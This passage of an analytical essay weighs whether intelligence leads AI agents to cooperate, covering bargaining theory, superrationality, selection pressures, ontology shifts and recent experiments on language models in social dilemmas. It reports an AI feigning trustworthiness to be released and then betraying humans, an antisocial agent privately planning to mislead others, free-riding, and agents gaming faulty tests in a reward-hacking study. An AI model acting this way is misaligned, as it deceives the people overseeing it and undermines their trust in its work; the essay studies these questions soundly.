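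Language models can already predict fairly well whether some programs will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, even when the strategies' names were replaced with meaningless labels. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs that could read each other's code, and models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

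### Who gets a share

Even agents that can trust each other's promises have to agree on terms. Suppose a clip maker and a staple maker dispute 100 units of steel. War would destroy 40 units, and the clip maker would have a 0.75 chance of winning the other 60. War is therefore worth 0.75 × 60 = 45 units to the clip maker and 0.25 × 60 = 15 to the staple maker. Any division that gives the clip maker between 45 and 85 units is better for both than war.

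The Nash bargaining solution is a standard way to pick one division. It maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. If the clip maker gets $x$ units, this product is

$$(x - 45)(85 - x)$$

It is largest when $x$ is 65, which leaves 35 for the staple maker. Instead of dividing the steel, the two could merge or build a successor with a compromise goal, a single goal that combines theirs with agreed weights. If $c$ units go into clips and $s$ into staples, they could tell it to maximise

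$$0.65 \log c + 0.35 \log s$$

This successor would also divide the steel 65 to 35. The logarithms make each extra unit count for less than the one before. Without them, the goal would be $0.65c + 0.35s$, and the successor would use all the steel for clips.

The weights reflect what would happen in a war. If the clip maker's chance of winning rose to 0.9, war would be worth 54 units to the clip maker and 6 to the staple maker, and the same rule would give the clip maker 74 units, even though neither side's need for steel had changed. Maximising total welfare could require a very different division. If each unit did three times as much good for the staple maker, the total would be highest if the staple maker got everything, and the clip maker would rather fight than accept that.

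Suppose a village also needs steel but can neither fight nor offer anything in return. The clip maker and the staple maker don't need its consent to make a deal, so they can leave it out and get 65 and 35 units. Their compromise goal will then give the village no weight, unless one of them already cares about it. If they did need its consent, the Nash solution would split the 40 units saved by peace three ways, leaving the clip maker with about 58, the staple maker with 28 and the village with 13.

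Gauthier tries to limit what powerful agents can demand. He distinguishes "broadly compliant" people, who accept any terms that are better for them than no cooperation, from "narrowly compliant" people, who cooperate only on terms that are nearly optimal and fair. A broadly compliant staple maker would accept 16 units because it would get only 15 from war. A narrowly compliant one would refuse, and if the clip maker knew this, it would have reason to offer more. But refusing wouldn't help the village, because the others lose nothing if the village refuses.

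### Cooperating with agents who think alike

Ann and Bob might be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code or goals. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same answer. Ann can therefore rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently and compare only mutual cooperation, worth 3, with mutual defection, worth 1. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. He invited 20 friends to choose once whether to cooperate with all the others, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars per pair. Fourteen defected and earned \$43 each, while the six who cooperated earned \$15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned \$57.

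The argument doesn't require the players to be exact copies. Suppose that, whichever option Ann picks, Bob has a probability $m$ of picking the same one. Her expected payoff is $3m$ if she cooperates and $5 - 4m$ if she defects, so cooperating looks better when $m$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the objection that Ann's choice doesn't cause Bob's, and that she gets more by defecting whatever he does. Philosophers still disagree about whether Ann should consider what her choice reveals about Bob's, as evidential decision theory holds, or only what her choice causes, as causal decision theory holds. Even on the evidential view, intelligence alone doesn't give Ann reason to cooperate. She and Bob must also reason in similar ways, and a superintelligence might reason very differently from a human.

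Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies this idea to civilisations that can never communicate. Suppose the universe, or a collection of universes, is so vast that it contains many such civilisations that reason alike but want different things. One values art, another values wilderness, and each can give up 1 unit of what it values to create 4 units of what the other values. If a civilisation's decision to give raises its estimate of the probability that the other gives too by $d$, its expected gain is $4d - 1$, so giving is worthwhile if $d$ is above ¼. Oesterheld concludes that agents who accept this reasoning should act on a compromise goal that includes the values of all the others who accept it.

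This argument comes closer than the others to deriving concern for the whole from an understanding of one's place in it. But art is still the only thing the art lovers value for its own sake, and they would stop creating wilderness if they learned that the two decisions weren't linked. They also have no reason to change their goal, because nobody far away can observe it and acting as if they had changed it is enough.

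Choosing the weights is a problem here too. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure what others value and what they can do. Treutlein argues against choosing the weights by putting everyone's goals on a common scale, and suggests that agents who can't communicate could naturally settle on the Nash solution. But some of them can sometimes do better by abandoning the compromise and cooperating among themselves, much as the clip maker and staple maker leave out the village. Creatures that don't reason about such decisions, such as cows, would count only if some of the agents cared about them.

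### Would a paperclip maximiser repay its makers?

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects some people's hope that this sort of decision theory would lead a superintelligence to leave humans at least a few stars. He agrees that a paperclip maximiser might cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but only if the other player's choice depends on the maximiser's in the right way. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the maximiser would defect, because the rock will "cooperate" anyway.

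Suppose humans have to decide whether to release an AI that could later give them half the universe. The probability that they release it is $a$ if it would share and $b$ if it would betray them and keep everything. The AI can expect $a/2$ of the universe if it would share and $b$ if it would betray them, so being the sharing kind is better only if $a$ is more than twice $b$. If humans release 60 per cent of the AIs that would share and 50 per cent of those that would betray them, sharing has an expected value of 0.3 and betrayal 0.5. Humans this bad at telling the two apart would be almost as easy to exploit as the rock. At 90 and 30 per cent, the expected values would be 0.45 for sharing and 0.3 for betrayal, so the AI would have reason to share.

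Soares doubts that people could tell the two kinds apart so well. An AI has a strong incentive to look trustworthy whether or not it is. It might also hide a feature that only a more capable mind would notice, so that it could cooperate with that mind and still betray humans. This is the kind of undetectable difference that undermines cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to check its side of the bargain could probably build one that wanted good things for humans anyway.

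Giving up a smaller share is easier to justify. If the AI had to give up only a millionth of the universe, $a$ would need to be only about a millionth larger than $b$. Soares replies that a superintelligence could still become almost certain that the humans had looked for the wrong things, and that even one star system is worth a lot of paperclips. One commenter thinks this means humans can't hope to get half the universe but can still hope to get a tiny fraction. If the AI did hand over a few stars on these grounds, it would do so in exchange for its release, and it would still want only paperclips.

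## Do competition and learning narrow the goals of powerful agents?

Even an agent that never rewrites its goal to win trust may lose out to agents with other goals, or learn something that leaves its own goal without a clear meaning. Arguments from competition and learning are about which goals are likely to arise and last, so their supporters can accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

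### Selection for intelligence

Almost any agent would share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Writers often call these "Omohundro drives", after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The philosopher Nick Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, 2017). He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones.

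People probably acquired many of their final goals in this way. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly traces our deep instincts to what our ancestors needed to do to have grandchildren. But a goal that began as a means can stop serving its original purpose. Sweetness was once a sign of calories, but people now buy sweeteners that have none, and they have sex using contraception. Pollack replies to Land that if nature offers no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, such as loving his neighbour.

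*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace, turns Land's idea into an argument about competition. An AI with a thin goal, such as making paperclips, has to keep reinterpreting that goal as its theory of the world changes. It has to reject changes to itself that would make it more effective but weaken the goal. It also has to hold off rivals that directly aim to become more intelligent and keep their options open. Lumpenspace concludes that these rivals will tend to win, so powerful agents will converge on wanting more intelligence.

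Even if this were right, it would not support the interdependence argument, because Lumpenspace denies that the winners would share human morality and does not expect them to coexist peacefully with us.

How much the thin goal matters depends on what it costs. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One wants intelligence and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other wants paperclips, which slows its growth to 9 per cent. After $t$ years, the first group is larger than the second by a factor of

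$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^t$$

After 500 years this is about 96, and the paperclip makers have only 1 per cent of the total.

But a patient paperclip maximiser would put off making paperclips until it was safe to make them. Until then it would study, build and improve itself as hard as its rivals, because this would lead to more paperclips later. Its only disadvantage would be the extra work of keeping its goal up to date. If its rivals grew by 10 per cent a year and this work reduced its own growth rate by a millionth, it would take more than seven million years to fall to half their size. No agent could grow that fast for that long, because even one that started with a single atom would use up the observable universe in about 2,000 years.

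Lumpenspace anticipates this reply and answers that pursuing intelligence as a means "for now" isn't enough, because the AI's motivation must survive repeated changes in how it understands the world. This worry is fair, but it also applies to the goal of intelligence. An AI that wants more intelligence must decide whether this means faster thought, better mathematics or more minds, and its answer may change as it learns.

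Lumpenspace also thinks a reflective AI would notice that its goal was only an accident of training. But the AI might not care. Parents know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they go on loving them.

Land suggests a better reason to expect goals to drift, by changing the example of Gandhi's pill. The new pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. AIs may face many upgrades like this. A careful AI would test each one to make sure it would still want paperclips afterwards, while a reckless AI would install it at once. If upgrades came often and brought large advantages, the reckless AIs would outcompete the careful ones, and their goals might have changed many times along the way. But this gives no reason to expect the goals to drift towards anything in particular.

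### What competition rewards

Thinking uses energy, so competition does not always favour the most intelligent agent. A commenter on Lumpenspace's essay points out that ants are very successful, and that small AIs able to replicate using few resources and copy each other's methods might outcompete much cleverer ones. Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

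That is true of ants, but in a contest between machines, the less intelligent one could win. Suppose a clever space probe uses 30 per cent of its energy on thinking and a simple one uses 2 per cent. Among varied dangers, the clever probe's thinking may gain it far more energy than it uses. In a large, uniform region with few surprises, the simple probe has more energy left to copy itself, so it spreads faster. We should expect competition to produce as much intelligence as is worth the energy in a given environment, which may be less than the maximum.

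*There is only one goal or drive* predicts that agents will put their own survival first, because any organism that doesn't will disappear before it can achieve anything else. But selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, even if it kills the individual. A honeybee, for example, dies when it stings a mammal, and stinging persists because it protects the bee's relatives.

The AIs in use today face a different kind of selection. Heylighen observes that users and developers keep the systems they find useful, which makes AIs submissive and inclined to flatter. So selection could favour intelligence, rapid copying or flattery, depending on what the agents compete for and who decides which of them continue.

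Lumpenspace lists several observations that would count against the selection argument. One is agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Others are self-modifying systems protecting their original goals, and increasingly capable models keeping to their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly.

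Lumpenspace's main evidence so far is human history. An urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This suggests that goals broaden as minds become more capable. But Lumpenspace also mentions monasteries, and people who ruin their lives over chess. Human goals have spread in many directions, and most are not attempts to become more intelligent.

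### A winner with no rivals

Competition can select between goals only while rivals remain. A paperclip maximiser might get ahead early, disable everyone else and become a singleton, an agent or coalition that no rival can check. It would then face no further selection, even if its goal would have lost in a longer competition.

Lumpenspace accepts that this could happen, but argues that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. These tasks take intelligence. But the singleton could want intelligence only as a means, and it would have no rival to replace it.

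In the comments, Lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated their world and still decayed. But these empires had neighbours, and each generation of rulers brought its own aims, whereas an AI might be able to copy its goal exactly into each successor. If a singleton did this with a thin goal for a very long time, the selection argument would fail in the case that matters most.

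Other commenters complained that hardly anybody holds the view Lumpenspace attacks. The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, and one commenter thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The essay's defenders replied by citing an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The sample is small, but the result fits the complaint that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Lumpenspace's argument is a reasonable objection to that reading, but it does not affect the thesis itself.

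### Guards for the paperclips

A singleton that wanted only paperclips might still fill the universe with intelligence. Paperclips can't defend or repair themselves, or detect an approaching asteroid, so a far-sighted maximiser would need to create minds to look after them.

The maximiser couldn't run everything from one place. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a guard there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth and would need to make its own decisions. Conditions would also differ from place to place, and a guard that specialised in local dangers would need fewer resources than one prepared for everything. The maximiser would therefore have reason to create many independent and varied minds, which some futurists have hoped for as an end in itself.

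The minds guarding the paperclips would not need to be human, and they might not have lives worth hoping for. They might experience nothing, or spend their existence worrying about paperclips. If suffering made them more vigilant, the maximiser would have a reason to make them suffer. It would also have to keep each guard loyal through years without contact. Loyal guards could choose only how to protect paperclips. If the maximiser failed to keep them loyal, their goals might drift, and the universe might not end up full of paperclips.

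If the argument is right, intelligence will be most spread out where dangers are varied and communication is slow. The argument would look much weaker if distant outposts ran well on fixed instructions, or if the maximiser faced so few remaining threats that a handful of guards could deal with them.

### When a goal loses its meaning

Learning can change a goal even if the agent has no competitors. An ontology shift, a change in the basic concepts an agent uses to describe the world, may leave the agent's old goal undefined.

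In 1800, many chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. Suppose somebody at the time builds an AI to collect as much caloric as possible, and the AI then discovers that heat is the motion of molecules and that the fluid doesn't exist. It could conclude that every plan collects zero caloric, which would leave it with no reason to prefer one plan to another. Or it could look for the closest thing in the new physics. Two candidates are the energy stored as heat and entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out the energy is.

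| Process | Total caloric, in the old theory | Energy stored as heat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing hot and cold water | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Running an ideal steam engine | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |

Energy behaves like caloric when the water mixes, but entropy does in the steam engine. An AI that chose energy would avoid running steam engines because they turn heat into work. One that chose entropy would have no reason to avoid the engines, but would mix hot and cold water wherever it could. The two AIs started with the same goal and made the same discovery, and the physics doesn't determine which of them has understood the goal correctly.

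In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor uses shifts like this to argue that goals depend on intelligence but do not necessarily converge as it increases. Taylor calls part of an agent "orthogonal" if it is basically independent of the agent's intelligence, and "diagonal" if it converges on a single point as intelligence increases. According to the obliqueness thesis, agents don't divide neatly into orthogonal values and diagonal beliefs, because some parts change with intelligence without converging. Taylor therefore rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis on Arbital and Land's claim that all minds converge on the same goals.

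Taylor suggests that paperclips are most natural as a goal for minds of about human intelligence, and become an awkward category for much smarter ones. That may be true, but a chemist who learns about atoms can still find the paperclips in a drawer. Scientists abandoned caloric because it turned out not to exist, and modern physics gives much less reason to abandon paperclips as a category.

Another of Taylor's arguments is that we can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Suppose a farmer chooses the crop $a$ with the highest score

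$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of weather $w$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much the farmer values what crop $a$ yields in that weather. The farmer thinks the chance of drought is 20 per cent and otherwise expects rain. Millet is worth 50 in a drought and 10 in rain, while rice is worth nothing in a drought and 20 in rain. Millet scores 18 and rice scores 16, so the farmer plants millet.

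A second farmer thinks the chance of drought is one in three, but cares half as much about any result in a drought. This farmer scores millet at 15 and rice at about 13.3. The second farmer's score for any crop is five-sixths of the first's, so the two would rank all crops the same way. We could explain the same behaviour by different beliefs or different values. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor doubts that it leaves values unchanged.

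Taylor also applies this to Arbital's payment argument, in which aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. The argument replaces a desire for paperclips with a strange belief about what aliens will reward, and more intelligent people would revise that belief.

But the farmer example shows only that an observer can describe the same choices in two ways. An engineer building a robot farmer could store the probabilities in one file and the values in another, and update only the first. Taylor considers the farmer argument weaker than one about consistency. Suppose an agent prefers paperclips to staples, staples to tacks, and tacks to paperclips. It will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps it will have what it started with and be three cents poorer. More intelligent agents tend to avoid such losses, so they tend to have more consistent goals.

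Competition would strengthen the pressure for consistent preferences, because others would gladly take money from an agent whose preferences were inconsistent. But maximising paperclips is about as consistent as a goal can be. Human values are much less consistent, so this pressure is more likely to change them.

Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from lining up, but admits that it's unclear what question this answers. Taylor predicts that minds will change their values as they become more intelligent, but won't all end up with the same ones. Taylor would drop the argument from ontology shifts if someone found a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts. If all advanced minds converged on one goal, that would refute the obliqueness thesis.

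In a comment, the computer engineer Wei Dai replies that making sure AIs have the right values is as important as ever, as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those match ours. Likewise, if goals change with intelligence but don't converge, only some may come to include concern for everybody in the network.

### The cost of switching goals

*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two possible meanings of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. One is that a designer could build an AI for any goal. The other is that a finished AI could switch between arbitrary goals while running. The essay argues that this second ability requires a lot of computation.

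Suppose a robot has to cross a city to reach a pharmacy. One kind of robot plans its route using a map, a program that searches for routes, and a separate description of its destination. If it can go four ways at each junction and looks ten junctions ahead, it has $4^{10}$ routes to compare, or more than a million. But its owner can send it to a bakery just by changing the destination.

Another kind of robot learns by trial and error which way to turn at each junction to reach the pharmacy. It can decide almost instantly, but it needs retraining to find the bakery. It may have learned nothing about where the bakery is, because that never affected its reward. Developers often build systems like this because planning from scratch each time takes much more computation.

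We should therefore expect efficient AIs to specialise, unless being general requires few extra resources. If one AI could switch between unrelated goals using no more resources than specialised AIs that each pursue one, that would be evidence against the argument. A commenter suggests that models trained on large amounts of human data already have a limited version of this ability, since they are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have.

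An agent needs the extra resources to be able to switch goals, so an agent with a single strange goal doesn't need them. If the routes are equally hard, a robot that can only find the pharmacy is no more efficient than one that can only find the bakery. Another commenter argues that training an AI to chat makes friendly conversation the easy goal for it, and that training it to win long games would do the same for seeking power.

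Specialisation is also a problem for the interdependence argument, which depends on the premise that a capable agent needs an accurate model of the whole network. An AI trained only to make paperclips saves computation by ignoring whatever doesn't affect its output. It may understand its suppliers very well and know almost nothing about the people living downstream of the factory.

### Values learned with knowledge

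Heylighen traces the link between animals' intelligence and their values to natural selection. An animal that could identify poison only by eating it would soon die. Animals have evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Vision also picks out food and danger and largely filters out the background.

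Animals don't add these selectors into a single score. A hungry animal may approach food until a twig cracks, and then run away. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes animals adaptable, and that an AI pursuing only one goal could succeed only in a very small niche. Such an AI doing well in unfamiliar surroundings would be evidence against his view.

This account is convincing for animals, but Heylighen accepts that only part of it applies to language models. They did not evolve to keep themselves alive, and they stop if the power fails. Like animals, though, they acquire knowledge and values together, which they do by learning to predict human writing. Heylighen predicts that a language model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how. Almost nothing it had read, apart from discussions of Bostrom's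 example, would make that a plausible next step.

A model that suggested it after ordinary training would count against this prediction. The prediction is less secure for systems that also learn from rewards. Heylighen acknowledges that such systems exploit loopholes to earn rewards without doing what their designers wanted. The more of its skill a system gets from rewards, the less reason we have to expect it to pick up the values in human writing.

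Heylighen also acknowledges that users can bypass a model's safeguards. If someone does this and gets working instructions for a bomb, the model has used its knowledge without the values that normally restrain it. So learning knowledge and values together doesn't make them inseparable.

Learning from human writing also doesn't ensure that a model's values are good. Heylighen assumes that most authors follow conventional ethical norms, but those norms depend on who is writing. A model trained only on the letters of slave owners would learn a lot about how plantations depended on enslaved people, and would probably also pick up the owners' views about them.

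## Do more capable language models cooperate more?

If understanding a network leads an agent to care about its members, more capable language models should cooperate more. At the very least, models should treat others more similarly as their knowledge becomes more similar. Researchers can look for both effects by having models of different sizes and generations play the same games.

### Similar skill, different conduct

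In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions and bargaining games, and recorded 826,990 decisions. Before each decision, the model read the rules, the history of the game and the total number of rounds, usually ten.

The models were about equally good at strategy. Affonso measures how much they differ by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which was 0.06 for coordination (settling on compatible choices) and 0.11 for strategic depth (reasoning about what other players will expect). But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

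A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same developer, but newer models could cooperate much more or much less than older ones:

| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older and newer | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google, older and newer | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |
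| OpenAI, smaller and larger | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
| Anthropic, smaller and larger | Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, 39–40% | Four Sonnet and Opus models, 69–72% |

Model size explains little of the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models. GPT-5 Nano is in a smaller size class than GPT-4o Mini, but GPT-5 Mini, which is in the same class as GPT-4o Mini, cooperated only 6.3 per cent of the time.

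The comparisons by size are less reliable, because the larger models faced different opponents. The smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The larger ones played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. Over ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates ten times with an opponent that always cooperates and once with an opponent that always defects. If half its opponents always cooperate and the rest always defect, it cooperates 55 per cent of the time. If only a quarter always cooperate, the same strategy cooperates 32.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 played roughly this way, cooperating 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection.

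Affonso suggests that models learn strategy from the text that all developers use, and learn how cooperative to be from later training that each developer does differently. The experiment can't establish this explanation, but it would account for why the models converged in strategic skill but not in cooperation. That pattern fits poorly with the interdependence argument, which implies that concern for others follows from understanding.

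### When nobody can retaliate

In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives something up and gains nothing later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57 per cent of tenth rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso concludes that Gemini cooperates as a means to an end, while Claude seems to value cooperation for its own sake.

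The conclusion about Gemini is convincing because its behaviour changed exactly when its incentives did. The conclusion about Claude is less convincing because, as Affonso acknowledges, Claude may simply not have tended to reason backwards from the end of the game.

Models seem to cooperate less when a game has only one round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that all the modern models it tested defected almost every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

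This resembles Hofstadter's argument that players who think alike should expect to make the same choice. But Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They may have been responding to the mention of similarity rather than to what a similarity score implied about the other player.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often people and models cooperate when they keep the same partner and when they change partners. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed, as we would expect if they cared about retaliation. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, while Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent when partners changed, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. Fear of losing a partner's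 cooperation doesn't explain the models' results, but the results don't show that the models care about their partners either.

### Learning to free-ride

Some models reason at length before they answer, which ought to help them understand how their results depend on other agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often contributed less to a shared fund. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven belonged to the same fund, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor. Agents could also choose a fund whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

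Two non-reasoning models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, contributed an average of 18.7 and 13.7 tokens. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, and none of the four non-reasoning models ever gave so few.

More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. So the difference between the two groups of models may be due more to how OpenAI trained its reasoning models than to reasoning itself.

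*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in two simulated worlds. Five copies of a model played on the same map five times and kept notes between attempts, but could not talk to each other. In one world, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and only picking apples earns a reward. After a successful attempt, one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning over the five attempts. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol, also cleaned less in total and earned less.

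The other world is an orchard where picked apples grow back faster if more apples are left nearby. Every team stripped the orchard bare before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow, and kept its orchard going much longer than the other models did. It also earned the most and shared its returns more evenly than most. But its orchard lasted longest on the second attempt. Its agents were all copies of the same model, yet from the third attempt on, nearly all of them decided that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others would take whatever they left.

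Guo and colleagues also put Claude in a team with four other models, all different. It kept cleaning the river to its own disadvantage, and the team picked more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's own. In the orchard, however, Claude soon stopped holding back and wrote "Eat fast." It cooperated less because it had learned more about the agents it depended on, and its conclusion was sensible given how they behaved.

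The best model in these tests did more for its group than weaker models did, though each model played on only three maps per world. Guo and colleagues conclude that stronger models "delay these failures rather than avoid them".

### Paying when there is nothing to protect

A group can also look cooperative when its members aren't responding to their situation at all. In the game that Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used, six players start with 40 units each. There are ten rounds, and in each one a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a group target of 120. If the group falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$. Players who each pay an equal share of 20 keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep

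$$40\,(1-p)$$

This is less than 20 when $p$ is above one half, so the group then does better by paying. At lower risks, it does better on average by paying nothing, and at zero risk any payment is wasted.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. When the risk was zero, only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules met the target in half their games at a risk of 90 per cent and in none at 10 per cent.

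The researchers separately asked three models whether paying or keeping the money would earn more. The models usually answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. Their payments hardly changed, so knowing which choice would earn more didn't guide what they did.

Adding a sentence to a neutrally worded prompt saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered made more difference. At zero risk, it cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payments from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20 still paid more than 36 of its 40 units. This suggests that some of the apparent generosity came from how the models interpreted the task when the prompt didn't state a goal.

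The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but often badly. In 1,000 games with partners that followed fixed rules, they made the best possible choices only 186 times, and each time the best choice was to pay the equal share they tended to pay anyway. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always met the target, usually exactly. When the researchers replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which tends to pay nothing in the last round, the group met it in only 11 of 30 games.

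### One agent can change the group

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about people who use AI. In one set, the users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The resulting prosocial and antisocial models differed in their attitudes but got broadly similar scores on standard benchmarks of general ability.

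The researchers then had five agents fish in a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Whatever was left at the end of each month doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons, the remaining 50 grew back to 100, so they could take the same amount every month. Five copies of the original model lasted the full year in all five runs. When an antisocial agent replaced one of the copies, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they averaged 3.7 months. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

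The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month and, in every run, privately planned to mislead the others. In one run, it took 30 tons in the first month, planned to take 12 in each of the next two, and took 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed. Its total was about 69 tons, whereas taking 10 tons a month would have given it 120 over the year.

A supporter of the interdependence argument could say that this agent was simply short-sighted. It was told to maximise its own long-term income, and it ruined the lake it depended on. A better planner might well have kept the lake alive, as a careful paperclip maximiser spares its mine. But it could have done so purely to protect its own income, and it could still have deceived the others whenever doing so increased that income.

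Training agents to be prosocial didn't guarantee success either. Groups of five such agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, which was worse than the original model.

Bad behaviour can also spread through a network. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

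When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, but 12 per cent if they posted warnings. The connections made the agents more alike, but whether the agents became more honest depended on what their neighbours did.

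### Knowledge or a value?

The interdependence argument would gain support if teaching a model about interdependence made it behave better. Laukkonen and colleagues tried something close to this with GPT-4o. They gave it 100 potentially harmful requests, either unchanged or with one of several prompts based on Buddhist ideas, and scored the answers out of 100 for safety:

| Prompt | Average score |
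|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 59.4 |
| Emptiness (hold beliefs and goals lightly) | 64.7 |
| Non-duality (self and other are not separate) | 71.3 |
| Boundless care (give priority to relieving suffering) | 71.6 |
| All the principles together, including mindfulness | 74.7 |

The non-duality prompt is the closest to the interdependence argument, and it raised the score by about 12 points. It included a claim about the world, that everyone's well-being is interdependent. But it also instructed the model to avoid "adversarial behaviors driven by self-centered priorities" and to consider the well-being of everyone involved. These instructions about what to value could have produced the whole improvement.

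To separate the two, researchers could give one group of models only facts about who depends on whom, another only the instruction to consider everyone, and a third both. If the facts alone made models more considerate, even when they had nothing to lose by harming others, that would be evidence for the argument. Laukkonen and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Their scores also measured more than safety. GPT-4o graded the answers itself, and 30 per cent of the score depended on depth of wisdom and empathetic tone, so an answer could gain points by sounding more contemplative. The requests tested how the model answered a user, not how it behaved towards other agents whose results affected its own.

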